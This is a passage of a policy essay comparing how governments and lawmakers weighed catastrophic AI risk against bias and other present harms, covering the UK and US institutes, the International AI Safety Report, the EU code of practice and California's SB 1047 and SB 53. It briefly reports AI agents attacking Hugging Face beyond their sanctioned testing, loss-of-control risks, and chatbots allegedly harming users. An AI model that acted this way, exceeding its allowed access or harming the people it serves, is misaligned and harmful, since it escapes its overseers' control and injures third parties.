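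Hogarth's claim is hard to reconcile with the launch, when the government named bias as one of the risks the institute would explore. It may still be a fair description of how the staff spent their time. If so, the critics were right about the original mandate, since the institute had barely acted on one half of it. Kyle's phrase about deciding what counts as bias makes the subject sound like a matter of taste. Some of it is, but Obermeyer and colleagues measured the bias in the hospital algorithm, and an institute of scientists could do similar work. Whether the department is the better place for this work depends on how much it spends on it and whether anyone there can examine a company's model.

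The institute's May 2025 research agenda is broader than the press release. Alongside cyber misuse, dangerous chemistry and biology, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, it includes work on how AI influences people and how well society withstands its spread. This work is relevant to harms like those alleged in the GPT-4o lawsuits, but the agenda includes nothing similarly relevant to harms from a benefits model or a hiring tool.

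### Why security outlasted fairness

A critic can read both histories as confirming the rejoinder, with the security half surviving because safety advocates had wanted it more. The British case offers some support. Ministers ranked harms by seriousness and left bias out, the kind of ranking Buolamwini had objected to. Kyle's statement to Parliament, as reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), also gave the safety community's distinctive worry as one reason for the institute's work. It cited the international report led by Bengio for the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them.

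The American record fits this reading badly. Biden's order named the evasion of human control, but Lutnick's examples of demonstrable risks leave it out. Trump revoked the compulsory reports, the measure closest to what safety advocates had asked for, on the same day as the instructions on workers and civil rights. The administration also removed the word "safety" from the institute's name and from the terms offered to its partners. An administration acting on the advocates' advice would have kept at least one of the three: the concern about human control, the reports or the word "safety".

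National security explains more of what happened. Concern for it would lead governments of different parties to keep the work on weapons and cyberattacks, as a Labour government and a Republican one both did. It also explains the timing of the 2026 order, which followed a demonstration that a model could break into software. And it explains which present harms stayed in the British remit. The institute gained a team for fraud and images of child abuse, which are the work of criminals, from whom a government can promise to protect its citizens. But a welfare office that scores claims is carrying out government policy, and in the Dutch case the government itself did the harm.

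The two explanations partly overlap. Safety advocates have stressed pathogens and cyberattacks, perhaps partly because officials listen to warnings about them, and without the alarm of 2023 Kyle and Lutnick might have had no institutes to rename. Two countries are also too few to settle the matter. But neither explanation fully accounts for the American case. Trump's administration opposed the civil rights half on its merits, and would presumably have ended it even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. The American case is therefore weak evidence that concern about catastrophe displaced concern about discrimination. The charge of displacement is more plausible in Britain, where ministers said the change was meant to focus on the gravest risks.

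Tokson and colleagues hoped that fear of catastrophe would win over indifferent politicians, and in Washington it partly did. Some eventually backed testing models for cyber capabilities, but their support did not extend to bias. That difference may soon be harder to reverse. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would put the testing centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If Congress passes it, a future president could not abolish the centre alone. People harmed by a biased hiring tool would still rely on older discrimination statutes and whatever AI guidance agencies chose to issue.

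## Lists of risks: the International AI Safety Report and the EU code of practice

Peter Kyle defended the British institute's narrower remit by saying that his department would deal with bias. The International AI Safety Report and the EU code of practice defend their own omissions in much the same way. Such lists of risks determine which harms experts review for governments and, where a law relies on a list, which harms companies must test for.

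### The Bletchley Declaration

At the British summit of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a declaration that covers both kinds of harm. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) first lists human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy, and calls these issues "critically important". It then warns that "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models and some specialised ones, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional.

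The governments planned different work on the two groups of risks. For issues such as fairness and privacy, they welcomed efforts in "existing fora and other relevant initiatives". For frontier risks, they set their own agenda, which was to build a shared scientific understanding, develop policies based on the risks, support an international research network on frontier AI safety, and meet again in 2024. Addressing "both" therefore already meant that these governments would work on frontier risks and leave the other harms to other forums. This was not necessarily neglect, because UNESCO and the OECD had adopted principles on fairness and human rights in AI years earlier, while frontier risk had no comparable forum.

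### Three editions of the safety report

The governments at Bletchley also agreed to support an international scientific report on advanced AI. Bengio chairs it, and the British institute helps run its secretariat. Its independent writers decide the content and do not recommend policies. Its contributors come from more than one camp. Arvind Narayanan, who had criticised the extinction statement, was a senior adviser to every edition, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor joined the writing group in 2025.

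The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), appeared in May 2024. Its 75 contributors covered only general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task. They left out narrow AI, which performs one task or a few similar ones, citing a lack of time, the faster progress of general-purpose AI, and the weaker understanding of its risks. They acknowledged that narrow AI can lead to biased hiring decisions and harmful medical recommendations. The project therefore excluded the Dutch scorecard, the hospital algorithm, and any hiring tool not built on a general-purpose model from the start.

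Within that limit, the early editions covered present harms thoroughly. The interim edition had sections on bias, labour, the environment, privacy and copyright, and another on technical ways to make models fairer. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), kept all five subjects. It listed biased outputs and privacy violations among the harms that were "already well established", and gave about eight pages to bias and eleven to the environment, compared with ten to loss of control.

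Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limited *International AI Safety Report 2026* to "emerging risks", defined as "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". They acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than that of the 2025 edition, "which also addressed issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". The table shows which subjects had their own section in each edition.

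| Subject | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Environment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copyright | Yes | Yes | No |
| Market concentration | Yes | Yes | No |
| Global divide in AI research | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labour market | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fake content that harms individuals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
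| Human autonomy | No | No | Yes |

The International AI Safety Report leaves some harms to other assessments. This edition "aims to complement assessments that consider these broader concerns", meaning human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The only body it names as doing such work is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The report bases this choice on what it calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments that regulate before there is enough evidence may adopt useless rules, while governments that wait may leave people unprotected. The report argues that a careful review helps most where scientific understanding is thinnest. Bengio adds in his foreword that the change followed extensive consultation.

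This reason explains only part of the selection. Scams and sexual deepfakes stayed in, although Bengio and colleagues counted harms from AI-generated media among those with robust evidence. Bias was left out, although the 2025 report had described new evidence of subtler discrimination and concluded that no combination of known techniques could fully remove the established harms. Both findings suggest that bias still needed review. People can also measure bias in the newest models, so it isn't confined to old or simple systems.

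The 2026 edition still covers some present harms, however. Its new section on human autonomy reviews early evidence that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking. It also covers companion apps, which have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of greater loneliness and less social contact. This harm is close to what the families suing over GPT-4o describe. The edition drops several harms that AI ethics researchers had studied for years but adds one that chatbots had recently made prominent.

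The report's writers can also appeal to their original mandate. They cited the Bletchley Declaration's warning about frontier AI, and the research that governments promised at Bletchley did concern frontier risks. The first two editions covered more than that promise required. But the writers cannot assign work to a UN panel, and naming the panel does not ensure that it will study bias in general-purpose models. Until somebody does, governments that rely on this series for scientific advice will have to look elsewhere for a current review of the subject.

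### Systemic risk in EU law

The International AI Safety Report classifies job losses and weakened autonomy as "systemic risks", meaning risks that result from wide use of AI across society. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, uses the same term as a legal test to determine a company's duties.

The Act treats models and systems separately. GPT-4 is a model, and the ChatGPT application built around it is a system. Most of the Act's duties, especially those that protect fundamental rights, apply to systems. Companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the market, which the Act calls providers, have separate duties, with extra ones for models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers of those models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to keep the models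 and their infrastructure secure.

A risk is systemic if it is specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities" and has a significant impact on the EU market. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The impact may come from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure.

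This definition can support both agendas. Its reference to capabilities suggests dangers that only the strongest models pose, such as help with weapons, but it also refers to reach and fundamental rights, which suggests that discrimination by a widely used model could qualify too.

The Act left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in consultation with companies, academics and civil society. Signing it is voluntary but gives providers a way to show that they comply with the law. Bengio chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce risk, one of four. Mattias Samwald chaired the group on identifying risks, whose subject included the list of risks.

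### From six risks to four

In November 2024 the chairs and vice-chairs published Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They listed six systemic risks that signatories would have to treat as such:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over powerful autonomous models
- the automated use of models for AI research
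- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale illegal discrimination

Signatories to the code "may" add other risks, such as large-scale privacy infringements or harm to fundamental rights. The drafters left open what to do about sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent.

Discrimination was therefore on the compulsory list at first, but the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, objected that the drafters had put bias last and defined it narrowly despite plentiful research on biased models. CDT (2024) also objected that they had left out invasions of privacy and sexually abusive content, despite clear evidence of both.

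A second draft followed in December. In March 2025 the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set out two commitments for all providers of general-purpose models and sixteen more for those whose models carry systemic risk. It moved discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to an appendix of risks that signatories might consider. The appendix also included privacy and other fundamental rights, which had never been on the compulsory list.

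Organisations that work on rights protested quickly. WITNESS (2025), which works on video and human rights, thought the changes weakened safeguards "to no clear purpose". In its comments to the EU's AI Office, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had taken part in three of the working groups, complained that the draft moved further from the spirit of the Act. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the children's rights group 5Rights, ARTICLE 19 and others signed a joint letter to the responsible commissioner, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). The Future Society, much of whose work concerns the governance of advanced AI, also signed it, so at least on this point the protest came from both sides of the divide.

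The signatories of the joint letter reported that members of the European Parliament who had led the negotiations on the Act, together with a representative of the Spanish presidency that had negotiated for national governments, had written to the commissioner on 25 March with similar concerns. These people were well placed to say whether they had intended to leave discrimination to companies' discretion, although negotiators' later recollections do not decide what a law means.

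The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers only models with systemic risk, not AI systems. Its signatories must assess four specified risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A provider that concludes that discrimination by its model is not specific to high-impact capabilities does not have to assess it further as a systemic risk.

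The objectors won a duty to consider fundamental rights, but they did not get discrimination onto the fixed list. Automated AI research, which worries many safety researchers, also lost its separate place on the list, so the drafters did not simply adopt one community's requests.

### The drafters' reasons

One reason was legal. The drafters read the Act's definition to mean that a systemic risk must arise from what the most advanced models can do, so a harm that older models cause equally well would not count, however many people it affects. The words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" support this reading.

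CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) challenged it at length. CDT pointed out that the Act's recitals list harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy among the risks that general-purpose models can pose, and state that systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. CDT also cited research finding that larger models understood African American English better, yet could be more prejudiced against its speakers. If that finding holds generally, some discrimination gets worse as models become more capable and so meets the drafters' own test, though the finding doesn't show that every biased output does.

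Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch offer a broader explanation of why such tests favour some harms. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they argue that analysts tend to prefer risks with short causal paths that are easy to model. Less attention goes to the possibility that rights violations weaken democracy and so cause international coordination to fail, though they think this is as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI. They accept that this claim needs empirical research. The code fits their description, since it is much easier to link a model's knowledge of pathogens to a catastrophe than to link prejudice in its answers to the decay of institutions. But the drafters were applying a legal definition in which legislators had already included the reference to capabilities.

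The chairs gave a more practical reason in an explanation they published with the third draft. As quoted in the joint letter, they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by adopting a safety framework that many companies already used. The letter's signatories replied that only one of the companies' frameworks set out to address human rights and child abuse material in a meaningful way, and that Meta's and Google's omitted bias. This reason is the most damaging to the drafters, because a regulator that takes its list from companies' existing practice will leave out harms the companies have chosen not to study.

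The letter's signatories also feared that the chairs were under heavy pressure to shorten the code so that more companies would sign, but offered no direct evidence of this. The companies had regular but not exclusive access to the drafting process. The European Commission planned dedicated workshops for model providers and national governments after the third draft, and the chairs intended to hold others for civil society and for businesses that build on the models.

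### What the rest of the Act covers

The drafters' remaining reason was that other rules handle these harms better. CDT quotes them as citing the AI Act's chapters on AI systems, data protection law, and two laws on large digital companies, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The Dutch benefits scandal is a good first test of this claim.

The Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including selecting job applicants and deciding who is entitled to essential public benefits. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks to fundamental rights and examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Public authorities that use these systems must generally assess their effect on fundamental rights. A scorecard like the one Toeslagen used would fall under these rules, and its owners would have had to justify the citizenship indicator before using it. The EU therefore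 gives more legal protection against that kind of harm than New York's hiring law does.

The division works less well when the harm comes from the general-purpose model. Suppose a small company builds hiring software on a large developer's model, and the model rates applicants lower if they write in a certain dialect. Article 9 requires the company to manage risks, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own system or by providing technical information. CDT argues that a fault in the model falls outside this duty, because redesigning the hiring software is unlikely to change the model. CDT also has doubts about Article 10, on biased data, which applies to the model's developer only if that developer is also the provider of the high-risk system.

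CDT's conclusion is somewhat too strong, since a company that finds the fault can choose another model, add checks on the results or decide not to sell the product. But the company has to find the fault first, and the third draft required developers only to document their measures for detecting bias, not to share them with companies downstream. Those companies would have had to look for the problem with little information, while the developers, who are best able to correct the model, would have had little duty to look for it.

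The other laws leave gaps too. Data protection law can apply to a model, but regulators decide case by case whether it does. The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a model developer that runs neither does not have to make them. The Digital Markets Act regulates companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, but does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. A general chatbot may also fall outside the high-risk categories, even if many people use it for advice.

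The Act requires providers to report serious incidents, including breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Under the code's third draft, a company might therefore have had to report a discriminatory incident even though it had never been required to consider that risk beforehand.

Making some risks optional also weakened the checks that the third draft had strengthened. For each compulsory risk, providers had to set levels, including one they considered unacceptable, and have processes for withholding a model that reached that level. Outside assessors examined only the risks that the provider had identified. The duty to bring in assessors, the remedy both communities ask for, would therefore have done nothing about discrimination if a company had left it off its list.

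### Neglect or division of labour

A narrow list of risks is weak evidence of neglect if another instrument deals with the missing harms. In Europe, the AI Act has binding duties for welfare software and hiring tools that suit those harms better than a code for frontier models, and the code's critics do not dispute that these duties matter. But the Act and the code leave a gap between the developer and its customers when prejudice is built into a widely used model. Critics identified this gap before the code was final, and the drafters closed only part of it.

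The International AI Safety Report is harder to judge because it is advice and imposes no duties. It disclosed what it left out, gave a reason, and named a UN panel that might take up the omitted material. But the panel has no obligation to do so, whereas in the EU the same law imposes duties on both systems and models.

The two lists also affected each other. In March 2025 the objectors cited the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report as evidence of an international consensus that bias and privacy belonged among the risks of general-purpose AI, and CDT called the code an outlier. Eleven months later Bengio and colleagues dropped the sections on both. Anyone defending either short list can now cite the other as a precedent, although each set of writers had left the missing harms to someone else. Neither list is evidence that work on catastrophe took resources from work on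 discrimination, but together they make it easier for the next drafter to leave discrimination out.

The EU can still correct its list without amending the Act, because the code is guidance on how to comply and Article 55 covers every systemic risk, whether or not the code specifies it. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives the start of enforcement by the Commission's AI Office as 2026 for new models and 2027 for older ones. The fixed list will matter much less if the AI Office requires providers to justify any finding that their models pose no systemic risk of discrimination.

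## Coalitions in California: SB 1047 and SB 53

The protest against the EU code brought organisations from both communities together around a list that other people had drafted. Passing a law is harder for an alliance, because the partners have to agree on a text and then get legislators and a governor to accept it. In California, state senator Scott Wiener tried twice to pass a bill on catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Unions, women's organisations and parents' groups backed one or both, although neither bill dealt with the harms they usually campaign against. In the same years the legislature considered bills on automated firing, companion chatbots and biased decisions, so the support these groups gave can be compared with the support they received.

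### What SB 1047 required

As passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, calculated at average market prices for cloud computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have set the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds could change only with inflation, so a model that cost less would have stayed outside the bill however dangerous it was.

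The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which covered four kinds of event that a model might cause or materially enable:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties, or damage on the same scale, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
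- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The text set no number for mass casualties. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure they could shut it down completely, write a safety protocol, and publish a redacted copy. Before release, they would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and they could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general, and operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

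The attorney general could sue for damages. If a violation caused death, injury or loss, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For any model above the main threshold, 10% comes to at least $10 million.

Two other provisions had wider appeal. The bill would have barred developers from retaliating against employees who told the state that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer had broken no law. It would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who helped assess such risks. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research and "equitable innovation". A consortium of 14 people, including representatives of unions, ethicists and consumer advocates, would have planned it, but only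 after the legislature had set aside money.

### Why unions, parents and women's groups joined

Outside organisations can formally sponsor a bill in California, and three sponsored SB 1047. Only one, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, came from AI safety. It is the lobbying arm of the organisation that had published the one-sentence statement on extinction. Encode Justice, a youth organisation, began in 2020 by opposing a plan to use algorithms in bail decisions. Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic inequality.

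Their joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), names supporters from well outside either research community. They include the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the state's Federation of Labor Unions, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women (NOW), the Latino Community Foundation and more than 100 youth leaders. The sponsors also claimed that 77% of California voters supported the bill, but few voters have read it, so such a figure depends heavily on how pollsters describe it.

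Several supporters gave their reasons in letters to Newsom, some of which appeared in The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024). SAG-AFTRA pointed to SB 1047's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it based its authority on the deepfake pornography and theft of likenesses its members had already suffered. It called the bill a "measured first step". NOW cited experts' warnings of disaster and argued that vulnerable groups, including women, would be harmed disproportionately. Its president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a broader effort to hold large technology companies accountable. Fund Her, which helps elect progressive women, warned of a race to build the first "independent thinking AI" and compared the moment with the early years of social media.

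ParentsTogether Action (2024), which represents more than three million families, also wrote that parents were always catching up with threats to their children, from social media to gun violence, and now had a rare chance to act first. It asked for safety testing, whistleblower protection and public investment in computing. More than 125 Hollywood figures signed another letter, which said that grave threats from AI were no longer science fiction (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

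About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta endorsed SB 1047, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They had a specific interest in the bill because its whistleblower protections would have applied to people like them.

These partners thought that companies that had escaped responsibility for earlier harms would escape it again. They did not claim that a biased hiring tool and an uncontrollable model have the same technical fault. The Dutch benefits scandal also supports this narrower, institutional version of the shared-cause claim. It was enough to hold an alliance together for one campaign, but it did not commit safety groups to anything on deepfakes, wages or children's use of chatbots.

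### Opponents and absentees

Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote letters against SB 1047, and the investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz led the campaign to stop it. They warned that companies would leave California, that China would overtake the United States and that open-source development would suffer. The former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, the progressive congressman Ro Khanna and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who pioneered image recognition, also opposed the bill. Anthropic had criticised it too, but after the legislature amended it in response, the company wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

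Some objections to SB 1047 overlapped with worries in AI ethics. In a letter to the speaker of the state Assembly, House Science Committee Democrats saw the bill as a danger to openness, which they argued promotes competition by giving small firms access to markets. Someone who counts concentrated power as a present harm could oppose the bill for that reason.

The charge that catastrophic risks distract from present harms came mostly from industry. In Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, the trade group's policy director, Todd O'Boyle, said the legislature was passing laws based on "science fiction fantasies" and should deal with "real-life bad actors and harms" instead. The argument is more credible from a group that campaigns for laws on those harms. The California Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, opposed SB 1047 and, the following year, a bill to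 require human oversight of automated firing.

The sponsors' list of SB 1047's supporters does not include DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League or the AI Now Institute, three of the best-known AI ethics organisations. Their absence does not show that they opposed the bill, because they have few staff and may have spent their time elsewhere if they doubted its premise. But the bill's broad support came from unions and campaigners who had little part in the dispute over extinction, so it is weak evidence of whether the two research communities can work together.

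### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom's (2024) veto message resembled arguments made by critics of the catastrophe warnings. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models proved as dangerous. He wrote that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model. He contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

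In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. Wiener complained that the message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. It does, but the two criticisms are consistent, because a law can regulate the wrong models too strictly and ignore the right ones.

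Newsom's later decisions are a better guide to how much weight his reasons carried. In 2025 he vetoed a bill on automated discipline and firing, which he could have signed if he wanted rules based on where a system is used and what it decides. If he objected to rules aimed only at the largest developers, he should also have objected to SB 53, but he signed it even though it uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His message can be read as endorsing the critics' argument, but his decisions match how demanding each bill was more closely than they match that argument.

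### What SB 53 kept and cut

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, helped write the principles for its replacement. The group's June 2025 report stressed transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener built SB 53 around much of it.

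A California Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis calls SB 53 "very light-touch" and lists the concessions Wiener made to opponents in the last weeks. The table compares the two bills.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million for one model | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
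| Harm in view | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care, and release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, if the incident raised the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, in most categories only after actual harm |
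| Largest penalty | 10% of computing cost, 30% for repeat violations, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors and advisers who assess risk | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Public computing cluster | Planned, if funded | Planned, if funded |

As in Illinois, the harm must also come from one of three kinds of model conduct, such as expert help with a weapon of mass destruction. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. Earlier versions of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, set a maximum penalty of $10 million and protected contractors. Wiener dropped all three provisions, so outside testers who discover a danger lack the protection the law gives to a developer's own safety staff.

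Most of the alliance stayed, and the safety organisations were now more visible. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, joined by the Secure AI Project. The committee's list of supporters has more than 50 entries, with Encode under three names. From the safety side, it includes the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. It also includes SEIU's California branch, the Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media, Oakland Privacy, TechEquity Action and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, all of which work mainly on present harms. SAG-AFTRA and NOW are absent. The committee lists neither the American Civil Liberties Union nor the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as a supporter or an opponent. It warned that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions after the final amendments.

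Anthropic moved from lukewarm approval of SB 1047 to an endorsement of SB 53. It wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and other companies already followed, which suggests the law would require little change from them. Anthropic, itself a competitor, also made the argument about race dynamics, that without such a law developers might cut back their safety programmes in order to compete. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, was more critical, describing the law as trading safety and liability provisions for speed after lobbying by the technology industry. StateScoop reported that other supporters, including the Center for Digital Democracy and Tech Oversight California, still urged Newsom to sign the bill because regulators had failed to act when social media appeared.

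### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the law's publication and reporting duties, while employees can sue over retaliation. People injured by a model cannot sue under the law.

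SB 53's first serious test came in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply and that Wiener called this a mistake. Like the Illinois law, SB 53 mostly requires reports only of incidents that cause injury or catastrophic damage. SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover the attack. Its reportable incidents included a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, and a critical failure of the controls around a model, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Lawyers could have disputed whether the attack met that condition, but OpenAI would at least have had to consider the question within three days.

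In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that it wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes it as a former opponent of SB 53 as well. The change would close the gap that the attack exposed, but it would do nothing for users like those whose families are suing over GPT-4o.

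In November California sued OpenAI under laws not written for frontier models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the company had created a public nuisance and broken a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices by testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A court has yet to decide whether he is right. Nuisance and unfair-practice laws apply to businesses of many kinds, and a prosecutor could also use them against a firm whose software cheats or injures ordinary customers. These old, general laws are a more promising example than SB 53 for the claim that present and catastrophic harms share remedies, because they reach companies whatever the size of their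 models and whether or not the damage is catastrophic.

SB 53's other effects are hard to see so far because the state's emergency office is not due to send the legislature its first anonymised summary of incidents until 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the choices California makes in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. This has already happened in part, since Illinois has borrowed the law's definitions along with their omissions.

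### Bills on present harms in the same sessions

The unions and campaigners who supported Wiener had bills of their own, as did legislators concerned with discrimination. The table lists the main ones.

| Bill | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2930 | Discrimination by automated decision systems | Set aside by its author, August 2024 |
| AB 2602 | Contracts for digital replicas of performers | Signed, September 2024 |
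| AB 2013 | Disclosure of data used to train generative AI | Signed, September 2024 |
| AB 1018 | Automated decisions in jobs, housing and health care | Held back by its author, September 2025 |
| SB 7 | Human oversight of automated discipline and firing | Vetoed, October 2025 |
| AB 1064 | Limits on companion chatbots for children | Vetoed, October 2025 |
| SB 243 | Safeguards in companion chatbots | Signed, October 2025 |
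| 2026 law | Firing decisions made by AI alone | Signed, September 2026 |

Performers got the best result, and they got it quickly. SAG-AFTRA describes AB 2602 as barring contract terms that let a digital replica replace a performer's own work, unless the contract specifies the intended uses and the performer was represented by a lawyer or a union. The union had made replicas an issue in its 2023 strike, so it had its own bargaining power and did not need a safety coalition to get this law.

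Parents' groups had mixed results. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he feared that its wording might in effect ban minors from using chatbots. SB 243, which he signed the same day, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. It also lets an injured person sue, which makes it a stronger law than SB 53 for a family like the Raines.

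Workers waited longest for protections. SB 7 would have let employers use automated systems but required human involvement in the decisions that matter most to workers, including discipline, firing and deactivation (when an app company cuts off a driver or courier). Newsom vetoed the bill two weeks after signing SB 53, objecting that its notice requirements would cover even harmless tools. In *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers*, Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state's Federation of Labor Unions, warned that the issue would follow him into a campaign for president. In September 2026 he signed a law on firing decisions made by AI alone. SB 53 gave unions three of the fourteen seats on the consortium that plans CalCompute, which still depends on the legislature for funding.

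The legislature did the least for people whom a biased system had refused a job, a flat or medical treatment, since AB 2930 and AB 1018 both stalled before reaching the governor. California's civil rights regulator did adopt rules in 2025 that apply existing discrimination law to automated hiring systems. But no new statute addressed the harms at the centre of AI ethics, those in the Dutch and hospital cases, and no coalition as broad as SB 1047's formed around them.

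It is easier to establish who supported SB 1047 than whether safety groups supported their partners' causes in return. In September 2024 a group of organisations sent Newsom a joint letter in favour of both SB 1047 and AB 2013, and Encode and Economic Security California Action already worked on issues other than catastrophic risk. But in their response to the veto, the sponsors promised to pursue "strong AI safety law" and mentioned no bill on discrimination, work or chatbots. When Encode's representative said "we don't have to choose when we deserve both", he meant public safety and innovation.

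A sympathetic reader could say that small organisations are entitled to lobby on their own subject, and that unions, which have far more members and money than AI safety groups, hardly needed their help with SB 7. That is a fair defence against a charge of bad faith, but a weaker defence of "address both" as a description of what safety groups do. Unions and women's groups used some of their influence on rules about biological weapons, in which they had no obvious stake. To match that, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund would have had to use some of its own influence on a bill like SB 7 or AB 1018. Endorsements take little effort, so convincing evidence would be hours of lobbying, testimony at hearings or a refusal to drop a partner's provision when opponents demanded it.

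The record does not show that SB 53 harmed the other bills. Employers had their own reasons to fight SB 7, and nothing suggests that Newsom would have signed it if Wiener had not introduced SB 53.

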